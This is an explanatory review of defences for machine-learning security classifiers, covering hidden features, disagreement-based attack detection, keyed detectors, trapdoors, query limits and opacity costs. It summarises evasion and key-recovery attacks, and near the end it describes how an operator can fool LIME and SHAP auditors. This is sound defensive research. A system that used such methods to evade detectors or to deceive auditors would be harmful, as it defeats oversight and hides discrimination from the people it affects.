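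In one public dataset, 25 of the 47 features scored zero. A neural network that used only features from this group was 98.79% accurate, compared with 98.83% for one that used features from every group. elShehaby and Matrawy then took models that other researchers had trained and replaced the most changeable features of each input with a fixed neutral value. This reduced the success rates of two attacks from 19.8% and 59.7% to zero.

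In another test, padding packets with random bytes had fooled an SVM in up to 39.4% of attempts. This rate also fell to zero, as expected, because padding changes packet sizes and the SVM no longer used them. The result shows that the score identified the features this attack depends on, but it doesn't show how well the system would resist an attacker who tried to change the remaining features.

When elShehaby and Matrawy replaced features with neutral values only after training, one SVM's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.44. (F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Training the SVM without those features kept the score at 0.99. Adjusting the decision threshold and the neutral values recovered much of the lost performance, but the drop is still a good reason to delete hidden features before training, as Sethi and colleagues'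 design does.

Ordinary feature selection won't necessarily find the features that attackers can't change. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) studied "conserved" features, which a malicious PDF file can't lose without ceasing to work. The researchers used a standard penalty to shrink three PDF detectors until each had as many features as there were conserved ones. Two of them included only three conserved features, and the third included one. The detectors needed 83, 154 and 510 features to include all the conserved ones.

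Whether a feature is hard to change also depends on what the attacker wants. An intruder who must reach one particular server can't change the destination address, but an indiscriminate attacker can pick another server. The deployed model should use features that the attacker can't change, because knowing their importance doesn't help anyone fake them. It makes more sense to hide features that attackers could easily change if they knew which values to imitate.

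### Watching for longer than the attacker acts

A defender can also gain informative features by collecting more data about each input. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies classifiers that identify the application behind an encrypted connection from its first packets. The defender is a censor who blocks some applications. Users try to evade the block by padding and delaying the first 30 packets so that the connection resembles a permitted application.

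The researchers tested two kinds of defence. One retrained the classifier on the first 50 or 100 packets, while the disguise still covered only 30. The other kept the 30 packets but removed features that padding or delay can change. Evasion here is the share of disguised connections classified as the intended permitted application.

| Classifier's data | F1 on undisguised traffic | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
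| 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| 30 packets, direction and timing only | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| 30 packets, direction only | 41.5% | 2.74% |

Watching 100 packets cut evasion by more than two thirds without making the classifier worse on ordinary traffic. Like hidden features, the later packets carry information the disguise doesn't cover, but the classifier uses them for its decisions, which leaves them open to probing. A user who found out about the longer window could try to disguise more packets, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

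Removing the changeable features reduced performance far more here than in elShehaby and Matrawy's tests. Without packet sizes, the classifier's F1 fell by 35 percentage points, and with direction alone it misidentified much of the undisguised traffic too. The features that remained in the intrusion data were almost enough for classification on their own, unlike those that remained in the encrypted traffic. A longer window avoids that loss, but the defender has to decide later and store more data about every open connection.

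## Using hidden features to detect attacks and retrain

Features that the defender keeps out of the deployed model can help reveal an attack. Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect system (2018) uses one model to respond to users and keeps a second model, trained on different features, private. Attackers can probe only the deployed model, so the two models should disagree on many of the inputs that fool the deployed one. The system raises an alarm when disagreement increases.

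### Dividing the features

Each model needs enough good features to classify well on its own, and a random split might give most of them to one model. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore rank the features by how well each separates the two classes in the training data, then assign them alternately to the two models. With six features, the deployed model gets those ranked 1, 3 and 5, and the private model gets 2, 4 and 6.

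Using hidden features this way requires data with enough redundancy that a classifier can be accurate with only some of the features. On five security datasets, a linear SVM with all the features was 96.2% to 99.9% accurate. When the features were split in two, an SVM using the weaker half was still 92.1% to 99.8% accurate. Accuracy fell most on the phishing data, by about four percentage points.

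Dealing out ranked features alternately can separate correlated ones, such as mouse speed and travel time. These two probably distinguish people from bots about equally well, so they would get neighbouring ranks. An attacker who corrected one would also correct the other. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features need a more careful split, and suggest grouping them first. The split is easier when the features come from separate sources, as in a login system that checks both a face and a fingerprint.

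### The alarm

For each input, let d_t be 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree. The system keeps a running average,

P_t = λP_{t−1} + (1 − λ)d_t, where λ = (N − 1)/N.

N is the chunk size, which controls how quickly old inputs lose their influence. The alarm goes off when

|P_t − P_ref| > θσ.

P_ref is the normal level of disagreement and σ is its standard deviation. To estimate them, the defender divides the training data into ten parts, trains both models on nine, measures their disagreement on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. The defender also chooses θ, the number of standard deviations to tolerate.

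Suppose N is 500, normal disagreement is 0.05, σ is 0.01 and θ is 3. The alarm then goes off if the average rises above 0.08. (It also goes off below 0.02.) When an attack pushes disagreement up to 0.35, the expected average after n more inputs is

0.35 − 0.30 × 0.998ⁿ.

This passes 0.08 after about 53 inputs.

The defender waits until this point to have people label the next 500 inputs, then checks the deployed model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has dropped by more than θ standard deviations, the defender treats the attack as confirmed, retrains both models on the newly labelled inputs and calculates a new baseline. Otherwise, the alarm was false.

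In the experiments, the defender gets labels immediately on request, but real labels can take much longer. Smutz and Stavrou, for example, identified the malicious files among their PDFs by running many antivirus engines on them months after collection. A short burst of attacks may also end before the labelling starts. The deployed model would then look accurate on the labelled inputs, and the defender wouldn't retrain.

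### A single attack

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the system on simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker began probing after 1,000 inputs and launched the high-confidence attack after 10,000. During the probing phase, the attacker kept probes to about 5% of the malicious inputs to avoid attention.

The researchers compared Predict-Detect with a defender who never responded and one who had a label for every input. They also tested their earlier detector, margin density drift detection (MD3), which uses the same running average but counts the inputs on which the members of a single ensemble disagree. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs. Predict-Detect appears twice because the defender can either keep the same division of features when retraining or rank and divide the features again ("reshuffled").

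| Dataset | No response | Every input labelled | MD3 | Predict-Detect, split kept | Predict-Detect, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% |
| CAPTCHA | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Phishing | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% |

Without a response, accuracy was close to the 75% expected if nearly every attack got through. The classifier would then be right about almost every input in the first half of the stream and about half of those in the second.

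Predict-Detect detected all four attacks and needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs. Each alarm requires 500 labels, or 2.5% of the stream. On the artificial data, keeping the split led to a second, false alarm, which doubled the number of labels needed.

MD3 missed all four attacks, but the simulated attacker was almost ideally equipped to evade it because the high-confidence filter had removed inputs on which an ensemble's models disagreed, and MD3 used the same kind of ensemble. Nobody adapted the attack to Predict-Detect. An attacker who copied legitimate inputs, as a bot can with recorded mouse movements, might leave Predict-Detect's two models in agreement.

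The researchers also varied how many features they hid. Hiding just 10% was enough to detect the attack on every dataset, and in the artificial data that was a single feature. But hiding 10% caused one extra alarm on the phishing data and two on the digits, so they recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the important features.

### Keeping or reshuffling the features

Retraining with the same split can fail. In the two-feature example with X2 hidden, attacks at (1,0) have the same X1 as legitimate inputs at (1,1), so a model that uses only X1 can't learn to separate them. Blocking the attacks requires using X2, which attackers could then probe.

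Real attackers may imitate the deployed features only roughly, in which case a retrained model can catch them without new features. This probably explains why keeping the split worked so well on the CAPTCHA data. On the artificial data, keeping the split was eight percentage points less accurate than reshuffling.

Sethi and Kantardzic then simulated five successive attacks in streams of 100,000 inputs, with a chunk size of 1,000. After each attack, the attacker probed the current model and tried again.

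| Dataset | No response | Every input labelled | MD3 | Predict-Detect, split kept | Predict-Detect, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 94.8% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% |
| CAPTCHA | 54.8% | 97.6% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Phishing | 50.7% | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 95.0% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Reshuffling was more accurate than keeping the split on every dataset and used labels for 5% of the inputs. Keeping the split used labels for 5% to 7% because it sometimes caused extra alarms.

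These results leave out the main cost of reshuffling. The simulated attacker started afresh each time, whereas a patient one would remember what earlier probes had revealed. If each feature had an even chance of entering the deployed model every time, only one in 32 would still be unexposed after five models. For the CAPTCHA data, that is less than one feature out of 26. (Ranking the features again may move fewer of them than this, which would slow the exposure.)

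Sethi and Kantardzic found no documented attack that combined information from several rounds, but they thought one was possible. They advise defenders to keep the split as long as the retrained models are accurate enough, and to reshuffle only when an attack has made the deployed features unusable. That seems sensible, especially since keeping the split reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points in the repeated attacks.

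Retraining also gives attackers a chance to influence the new model. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds a pattern to harmless files and gets them into the defender's new training data. These files are correctly labeled, but the model may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker then adds it to malware. Success rates against the malware classifier rose from 77.7% to 85.5% when the attacker designed the pattern with one kind of substitute model, but fell from 78.5% to 73.7% with another. Both results are for 1,000 altered harmless files and the smallest permitted change. Sethi and Kantardzic left attacks on retraining to future work.

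### When attacks are rare

Half of the inputs in these streams were malicious, which makes an attack easy to detect. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of legitimate inputs and 65% of attacks. If half of all inputs are attacks, overall disagreement is 35%, as in the earlier example, and the alarm goes off after about 53 inputs. If 10% are attacks, disagreement is only 11%, and the alarm takes about 350 inputs. If 1% are attacks, disagreement is 5.6%, well below the 8% threshold. An attacker can therefore avoid the alarm by sending few enough malicious inputs, without knowing anything about the private features.

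For streams with few attacks, Sethi and Kantardzic lowered θ from 3 to 1.5. A lower threshold detects smaller rises but causes more false alarms. By a rough calculation, random variation alone would set off the alarm in the example about once every 3,000 inputs.

When attacks are rare, people also waste labels, because most of the inputs they check are legitimate. To reduce this waste, the researchers take up to half of the inputs for labelling from those on which the two models disagree, and the rest from those on which they agree. They tested this method on the artificial data, selecting inputs from the 500 that followed an alarm. The table compares it with random selection, using F1 scores for the whole stream.

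| Malicious inputs in the stream | Inputs labelled | Malicious share of labelled inputs, random | Malicious share, using disagreement | F1, random | F1, using disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10% | 43% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 25 | 8% | 48% | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 50 | 4% | 33% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 25 | 4% | 48% | 0.66 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the defender got one malicious example by selecting at random and twelve by selecting on disagreement. Selecting on disagreement may be the most useful part of the system, since it makes retraining much less work even if the defender learns of the attack in some other way.

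### Disagreement within one ensemble

Smutz and Stavrou had already used disagreement among classifiers to detect evasion, but without hiding any features. They studied PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files by combining the votes of 1,000 decision trees and uses 202 features. If between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious", the file counts as uncertain and needs a closer look.

Disagreement was rare in ordinary traffic. In a test on 100,000 PDF files from a network monitor, 273 of them malicious, PDFrate classified 1.6% of the harmless files as uncertain and every malicious file as either malicious or uncertain.

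They then tested nine kinds of evasion that other researchers had developed against PDFrate, using 100 files for each. Six added decoy elements to a malicious file, and three hid malicious content in a harmless one. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Classified as harmless | Uncertain | Classified as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, attacker knows only the features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
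| Decoys, attacker also knows the training data and type of classifier | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Malicious script in a harmless file | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Malicious program in a harmless file | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Malicious PDF in a harmless file | 93 | 7 | 0 |

With a larger training set, PDFrate no longer classified the attacks with scripts and programs as harmless, but it still misclassified 81 of the 100 embedded PDFs. The malicious PDF was inside a compressed part of the file that PDFrate didn't unpack, so none of PDFrate's 202 features could detect it. Holding back some of those features for a private model wouldn't have helped either. The defender needed a new kind of feature, in this case one measured after unpacking the file.

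Smutz and Stavrou also found that the members of an ensemble must use different features for their disagreement to be informative. They tested an ensemble of 100 SVMs on two attacks designed to evade a single SVM. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 files from the first attack and 92 of 100 from the second as malicious or uncertain. With 12.5% of the features, it flagged five and one. When the members differed only in their training examples, it flagged none.

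This casts some doubt on the comparison with MD3, whose members each used half of the features. Smaller subsets might have made MD3 more sensitive to the simulated attacks. The datasets are too different to be sure, because half of the 26 CAPTCHA features is 13, which is still fewer than the 20 or so in 10% of PDFrate's features.

Like Sethi and Kantardzic, Smutz and Stavrou found that disagreement helps to choose inputs for labelling. They retrained PDFrate with the 200 of 10,000 files that it had classified as uncertain or malicious. The new model correctly classified 99,506 harmless test files with high confidence, compared with 99,540 when trained on all 10,000.

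PDFrate can flag a single file, while Predict-Detect raises an alarm only after enough attacks to move an average. But every member of PDFrate's ensemble contributes to the answer, so an attacker can learn to evade nearly all of them, as the high-confidence filter does. The PDFrate website also showed users the exact share of votes, which Smutz and Stavrou advise against. A defender could use Predict-Detect's private model to flag single inputs too, but if users could tell which inputs it had flagged, for example because their messages arrived late, attackers could start probing the private features.

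### False alarms from harmless change

Changes in legitimate behaviour can also make the two models disagree more often. If many users switched from mice to touchpads, their click times might change while their pointer speeds stayed normal. If click time were a private feature, disagreement would rise, and the defender would pay for 500 labels only to find that the deployed model was as accurate as before.

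*Something Went Bump in the Data*, by the fraud-detection company SentiLink, describes a similar case there. In 2025, applications from one of its partners began to include email addresses, and SentiLink's drift monitoring registered a change. The model was still catching fraud and false positives had not risen, so the company reset the baseline. A defender using Predict-Detect would also have to reset the baseline after a harmless change, or the alarm would keep going off.

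Sethi and Kantardzic didn't test how often this would happen. The legitimate inputs in their simulated streams all came from the original training data, so legitimate behaviour never changed. The models had also trained on these inputs, and may have agreed about them more often than they would about new ones. The low number of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that there would be few in real traffic.

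The evidence for MD3 is better on this point. In 2017, Sethi and Kantardzic altered six datasets by swapping values among the least informative quarter of the features, which hardly affected accuracy. MD3 raised no alarms, while a detector that compared the distributions of the features raised twelve. On four security datasets that changed naturally over time, MD3 used labels for 5% to 19% of the inputs and came within about three percentage points of the accuracy achieved with full labelling.

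More recent studies of other detectors show that they can easily mistake a harmless change for an attack or miss a real one. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested detectors on networks of connected accounts, with one harmless change and four simulated attacks. A detector that used only each account's features raised an alarm for the harmless change and missed all four attacks. One that also used the connections between accounts classified all five correctly.

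The type of model can also matter. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tested a detector that trains the members of an ensemble to disagree about new data. It raised at most six false alarms per stream with neural networks, but with decision trees it often detected changes late and raised more than 15 false alarms on some streams. This detector works differently from Predict-Detect, but the result is a reason to doubt Sethi and Kantardzic's claim that the choice of model makes little difference.

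### Tests on real attacks

Nobody seems to have tested Predict-Detect against real attackers yet. All the attacks in the 2018 paper were lists of numbers that a program generated. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that existing datasets can't replace such simulations, because the attacks recorded in them were responses to other classifiers.

Much of the later research has also relied on generated attacks. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) noted that earlier work on drift in security had mostly ignored changes caused by attackers. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) used real Android apps spanning more than a decade, but computed the attacks with standard algorithms. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) started with six real malware families, altered the files with a program, and kept the versions that evaded a particular classifier.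 The attacks in these studies are more realistic than random changes to mouse speeds, but the studies don't test whether private features would have revealed them.

Real traffic may also be harder to interpret than the simulated streams. According to *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), drift in network traffic is permanent, is only partly due to attackers, and affects ordinary traffic as well as attacks. The paper also describes FeSAD, a ransomware detector that generates a new set of features when drift becomes severe. A defender who has no hidden features left might need a similar way to generate new ones.

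Researchers could still learn from existing attacks on PDFrate, which use real PDFs made by people who knew nothing of any private model. They could divide PDFrate's features between a deployed model and a private one, then count how many of the files that fool the deployed model also fool the private one. This would be a hard test of the private model because the attackers targeted all of the features. A fairer test would let attackers build new files against the deployed model alone.

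## Secret keys, decoys and restricted answers

A defender who must keep informative features in the deployed model can try to disguise how the model uses them. The detector can form its features with a secret key, so attackers don't know what it measures. The defender can also plant false clues, or limit what attackers learn from the model's answers.

### Keyed intrusion detection

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied Kerckhoffs's principle to intrusion detection, using a public design and a secret key. They built a simple anomaly detector for network traffic with a key in its algorithm, and showed in a proof of concept how the key could prevent a mimicry attack.

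Mrdovic and Drazenovic followed in 2010 with KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System). KIDS splits the content of a packet into words, and the key determines which characters separate them. With "=" and "&" as separators, the text "id=42&name=ann" becomes "id", "42", "name" and "ann". With "2" and "a" as separators, it becomes "id=4", "&n", "me=" and "nn". KIDS learns what normal traffic looks like when split this way. An attacker without the key doesn't know which words an attack will produce, so can't easily make them look normal.

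*Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) showed that an attacker who can send requests to KIDS and get feedback can recover its key with "only a small amount of queries". The attack worked under two different sets of assumptions about the attacker.

Such a key is probably weaker than it looks. A byte has 256 possible values, each of which may or may not be a separator, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. But an attacker who can test one value at a time needs only 256 tests, even if each takes several queries. A good cipher prevents this because a key with one wrong bit fails as completely as a key with a hundred wrong bits. An anomaly detector has to treat similar inputs similarly, so a partly correct guess tends to give the attacker useful feedback.

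KIDS fails Carlini and colleagues' test for an acceptable secret because queries can reveal the key. Replacing the key is also inconvenient, because the defender then has to retrain the model, which depends on the key.

### Anagram's secret mask

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram* (2006), described a detector whose secret is easier to change. Anagram replaced PAYL, the byte-counting detector that attackers had learned to evade with padding. It records every sequence of n consecutive bytes, called an n-gram, that occurs in normal traffic. A packet's score is

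(number of n-grams not seen in training) / (total number of n-grams).

In the full version, an unfamiliar n-gram counts five times as much if it also occurs in known attacks, so scores can exceed 1.

Anagram already resisted simple padding. The researchers filled attack packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of normal n-grams. The code still required 15% to 20% of the packets' n-grams, and Anagram detected all the attacks. But a more careful attacker might spread the code over many packets and surround it with enough normal content to keep each packet's score low.

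To make it harder for attackers to dilute their code with padding, Wang and colleagues' Anagram divides each packet with a secret random mask, a string of 0s and 1s that repeats along the packet. It joins the bytes under the 0s into one text and the bytes under the 1s into another, scores the two separately, and uses the higher score. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't be sure that the padding will end up in the same text as the code.

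The mask has to preserve most of the n-grams, so each run of 0s or 1s covers at least ten bytes. The researchers also limited the longer text to twice the length of the shorter, because very uneven masks caused many false alarms. With these restrictions and a threshold set to catch every test attack, the false alarm rate was about the same on average as without a mask, but it varied more from one mask to the next.

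Changing the mask doesn't require retraining, because Anagram compares both texts with the same record of normal n-grams. Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't learn the mask without breaking into the machine.

### Recovering the mask

*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that this assumption fails if attackers can send packets of their choice and find out whether Anagram considers them normal. In the attack, detailed in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (Pastrana Portillo, 2014), the attacker first constructs a packet that Anagram only just accepts, then places one unfamiliar byte at different positions. The packet becomes anomalous only if the byte falls in the text with the highest score, so changes in Anagram's answer show where the mask switches from one text to another.

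Some answers are misleading, for example when the byte lands in an n-gram that was already unfamiliar, so the attacker repeats the procedure with several starting packets and takes a majority vote. Pastrana Portillo tested masks of 128 to 256 positions and allowed up to seven texts, whereas Wang and colleagues had used only two. The table shows the average error in the recovered mask.

| Texts per packet | Error with 10 starting packets | Error with 40 starting packets |
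|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 4% |
| 6 | 64% | 8% |
| 7 | 68% | 7% |

More complicated masks were harder to recover, but 40 starting packets were enough for the design that Wang and colleagues had tested.

The number of queries is less certain. Pastrana Portillo reports averages of 100 to 6,000 queries with 40 starting packets, and at most two minutes of computing time. But moving a byte through all 128 positions of the shortest mask in each of 40 packets would take 5,120 queries to locate only one of the texts. The scale of the thesis's plots goes up to 400,000 queries. The attack is fast on a computer the attacker controls, but it may be noticed on a live network.

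A live attacker also has to find out how Anagram classified the traffic, since an intrusion detector normally alerts the network's operator, not the sender. Pastrana Portillo suggests that an attacker might have help from inside the network, or notice that the system takes longer to process some packets. Someone hired to test the detector could query it directly. Pastrana Portillo does not claim that the attack is feasible in practice.

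### When the mask helps the attacker

Cutting up a packet and joining the pieces creates unfamiliar n-grams at the joins, even in harmless traffic. Randomised Anagram therefore needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. An attacker who knows where the mask cuts can arrange an attack so that the cuts break up its most suspicious parts. Pastrana Portillo tried this with a small attack on web browsers.

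| Version of the attack | Score without a mask | Score with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| With ordinary padding | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Arranged to suit the mask | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The threshold with the mask was 0.55, so the arranged attack passed easily. Without the mask, the threshold was below 0.45, so Anagram would have caught all three versions.

By these figures, the attack with ordinary padding would also have passed the masked detector (0.53 is below 0.55), so the attacker didn't need to know the mask. In this example, the higher threshold did more damage than the leaked secret. This is only one attack, but it shows that a defender should check how much a secret weakens detection even if nobody discovers it.

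Pastrana Portillo suggests using a new mask for every packet, which would prevent his method from recovering the mask. He didn't test how this would affect detection. Changing the mask each time would also make Anagram a randomised detector without a lasting key, and an attacker could then resubmit a packet to estimate how often it passes.

A secret key also gives little protection if detectors with different keys make nearly the same decisions, as Vorobeychik and Li's well-trained spam filters did. An attacker can then practise on a detector with any key.

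### Decoys in neural networks

A feature left out of the model looks unimportant to an attacker even though it is important. A decoy looks like a reliable way to evade the classifier, but using it reveals the attacker.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed such decoys for image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They called them trapdoors. The defender sets one up as follows:

1. Choose a label to protect and a faint pattern, such as a small patch of altered pixels.
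2. Add the pattern to some training images and give them the protected label, whatever they show. Train the network on these and on ordinary images.
3. Run images with the pattern through the finished network and average the activity they cause in one of its inner layers. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
4. Compare the activity caused by each new image with the signature, and flag the image if they are too similar.

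The comparison uses cosine similarity. If g(x) is the activity caused by image x and S is the signature, the defender calculates

g(x)·S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖),

which is 1 when the two have exactly the same direction. The defender sets the threshold by measuring ordinary images and deciding how many false alarms to accept.

Trapdoors work because most attacks on neural networks search for a small change to an image that moves the network towards a different label. Training has made the protected label unusually easy to reach through the trapdoor, so the search tends to end there. The attack image needn't contain the original pattern, as long as it causes similar activity inside the network. In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and other photographs, trapdoors caught most images made with standard attacks and hardly affected ordinary classification.

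Carlini (2020) broke the basic version of the honeypot defense in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. His attack searched for images that fooled the classifier without resembling the trapdoor's signature. The defense no longer detected any attacks, although the changes to the images were no larger than before.

The detector's AUC fell to 0.02. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. At 0.02, the detector almost always rated the attack images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. A defender could respond by flagging images with unusually low suspicion scores, but the attacker could easily aim for a more typical score.

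The break was partial because Shan and colleagues had strengthened the defence before publishing it, to try to resist Carlini's attack. The original results came mostly from tests against attackers who didn't know about the trap.

A spam filter could use a similar decoy by accepting any email that contains a certain rare phrase. A spammer who found the phrase by probing might put it in every message, and the defender could then find all those messages with a text search. But the filter would have to let some spam through to keep the decoy convincing. The decoy would also miss a spammer who started from a real newsletter and never found the phrase. Trapdoors have the same weakness against indiscriminate attackers, who don't need to search for a small change.

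### Giving attackers less to work with

The simplest restriction is to withhold scores such as those in Proofpoint's email headers. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a plain verdict carries at most one. By this measure, an attacker who sees only verdicts needs about seven times as many queries to learn the same amount.

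A defender can go further and hide the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggested sending packets that Anagram finds suspicious to a "shadow server", a closely monitored copy of the real server that answers requests normally. The sender gets a reply either way. The defender can then also afford far more false alarms, because a harmless request that goes to the shadow server is only delayed. If the copy is 20% slower and handles a tenth of harmless requests, their average delay rises by 2%. (Wang and colleagues put it at about 1%, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

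An attacker can use the delay to infer whether the defender judged a request suspicious. Suppose replies normally take 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20, and replies to suspicious requests take 120. The attacker can learn little from one reply, but the average of 25 replies has a standard error of 4 milliseconds, so the difference would be easy to see. The defender could remove the difference by slowing every reply to match, but would then lose the advantage of using the shadow server only for some requests.

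Limiting the number of queries also slows attackers down. At 50 queries a day per account, an attacker with one account would need 20 days to send the 1,000 probes in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, and 180 days to send 9,000, the lowest median number of queries in Lowd and Meek's results. But an attacker with 20 accounts could send the 1,000 probes in one day. A limit strict enough to stop this might also block a company that legitimately sends thousands of emails.

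### Watching for a series of probes

Many attacks use a long series of slightly different inputs, which a defender can look for. The system stores recent queries, or compact summaries of them, and raises an alarm when a new query is too close to several earlier ones. Banning the account responsible is of limited use against a persistent attacker, who can open another, so the system should compare queries across all accounts.

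*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines how queries change instead of how close they are. It calculates the difference between each query and the next, then compares these differences. An attack program that gradually improves an image changes it in a recognisable pattern, while the differences between ordinary users' unrelated images have no such pattern. In tests with eight attacks, some designed with the monitor in mind, this method was more reliable than earlier monitors.

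Even so, attackers who know how a monitor compares queries can sometimes hide that their queries are related. Monitoring therefore works better alongside other defences than alone.

Monitors designed for images may also do badly on other data. Two unrelated photographs differ in thousands of pixels, so near-copies stand out, but legitimate inputs with only a few features can be much closer together. In Sethi and colleagues' artificial data with ten features, two legitimate samples are typically about 0.22 apart, while the anchor points attack typically moves at least 0.32 in a step. A monitor that looked only for close neighbours would therefore flag honest users before the attacker. Email has a related problem, because every newsletter produces thousands of nearly identical messages.

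Rashid and Such (2023) studied query monitoring for malware detectors, where most earlier defences had failed against attackers who probe the detector. They found that similarity between queries was a much weaker signal there than in other fields, because attackers alter malware differently from images. Their monitor combines several signs of an attack.

An attacker who trains a surrogate model can do most of the searching on it, where the real system's monitor cannot detect the probes. An attacker who copies recorded human behaviour may hardly need to probe at all. Restricting answers is therefore most useful against attackers who need many queries to the real system, such as a spammer who has a particular message to disguise.

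### The cost to honest people

Secrecy also affects people who aren't attackers. A loan applicant may pay off a credit card or close an unused account to look more creditworthy. If the lender keeps its rule secret, the applicant must guess which changes matter and how large they need to be.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) model loan applicants who can spend money or effort to change their features, and who do so if they believe it will get them accepted. The lender expects this and sets a stricter rule. When the rule is secret, applicants estimate it from a sample of earlier decisions, such as those their friends received. The researchers define the "price of opacity" as the error rate with the secret rule minus the error rate with the published one.

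Suppose people with a true score of at least 60 repay their loans, and any applicant can raise their apparent score by up to ten points. A lender who publishes a threshold of 70 makes no mistakes, because everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can.

If the lender keeps the threshold secret, the result depends on what applicants believe:

| Threshold that applicants expect | What applicants do | Good applicants rejected |
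|---|---|---|
| 70 (correct) | Those from 60 to 70 raise their scores to 70 | None |
| 69 | Those from 59 to 69 stop at 69, and those above do nothing | All from 60 to just under 70 |
| 74 | Those from 60 to just under 64 think it is out of reach and don't try | All from 60 to just under 64 |

A one-point error is enough to exclude everyone who needed to make an effort. If 15% of applicants have true scores between 60 and 70, the price of opacity is 15 percentage points. The lender also loses customers who would have repaid.

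Ghalme and colleagues also derive a condition under which secrecy is certain to increase errors. A simple version follows from counting. Let E be the share of applicants who get a different result because they misjudge the secret rule, and let e be the error rate of the published rule. Each applicant in E gets the wrong result under one policy and the right result under the other. At most a share e can be wrong under the published rule, so at least E − e are wrong under the secret one. Secrecy therefore makes the classifier worse whenever

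E > 2e.

The argument depends on the published rule working well even when people adapt to it. That is plausible for a lender if the changes applicants can make are small and hard to make. It is much less plausible for a spam filter, since a spammer who knows the rule can easily rewrite the whole message. But hiding the rule leaves honest senders guessing too, and a clinic whose appointment reminders keep disappearing may never learn which word is responsible. A shadow server, which also hides the verdict, would make such mistakes even harder to notice if it kept mail from arriving.

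### Misleading an auditor

Regulators and customers may want to know which features a classifier uses, for example to check whether it discriminates by race. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, explain a decision much as an attacker would probe the classifier, by changing the input's features and measuring how the answers change.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how a dishonest operator can hide discrimination from tools that explain a classifier by testing it on altered inputs. These inputs often contain combinations of features that real people don't have, so the operator can train a separate classifier to recognise them. It sends real inputs to a classifier that discriminates and artificial ones to a harmless classifier that uses unrelated features. The resulting explanation mostly reflects the harmless classifier.

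The researchers tested this on data about reoffending, crime and credit, with decisions that depended entirely on race or gender. In most cases, the tools no longer ranked the sensitive feature as the most important, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

An operator who monitors queries to detect and block an attacker's artificial probes can also use this monitoring to help deceive an auditor, by recognising the audit's queries and answering them differently. An auditor therefore needs more than query access, such as access to the model itself and to records of its decisions on real people.

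Leaving features out of the deployed model is less deceptive, because an auditor who concludes that they don't affect its answers is right. But with a system like Predict-Detect, the auditor would miss the private model, which uses those features to help choose which inputs people check by hand. If the features included nationality, the system could single out foreigners for inspection without any sign of it in the deployed model's answers.
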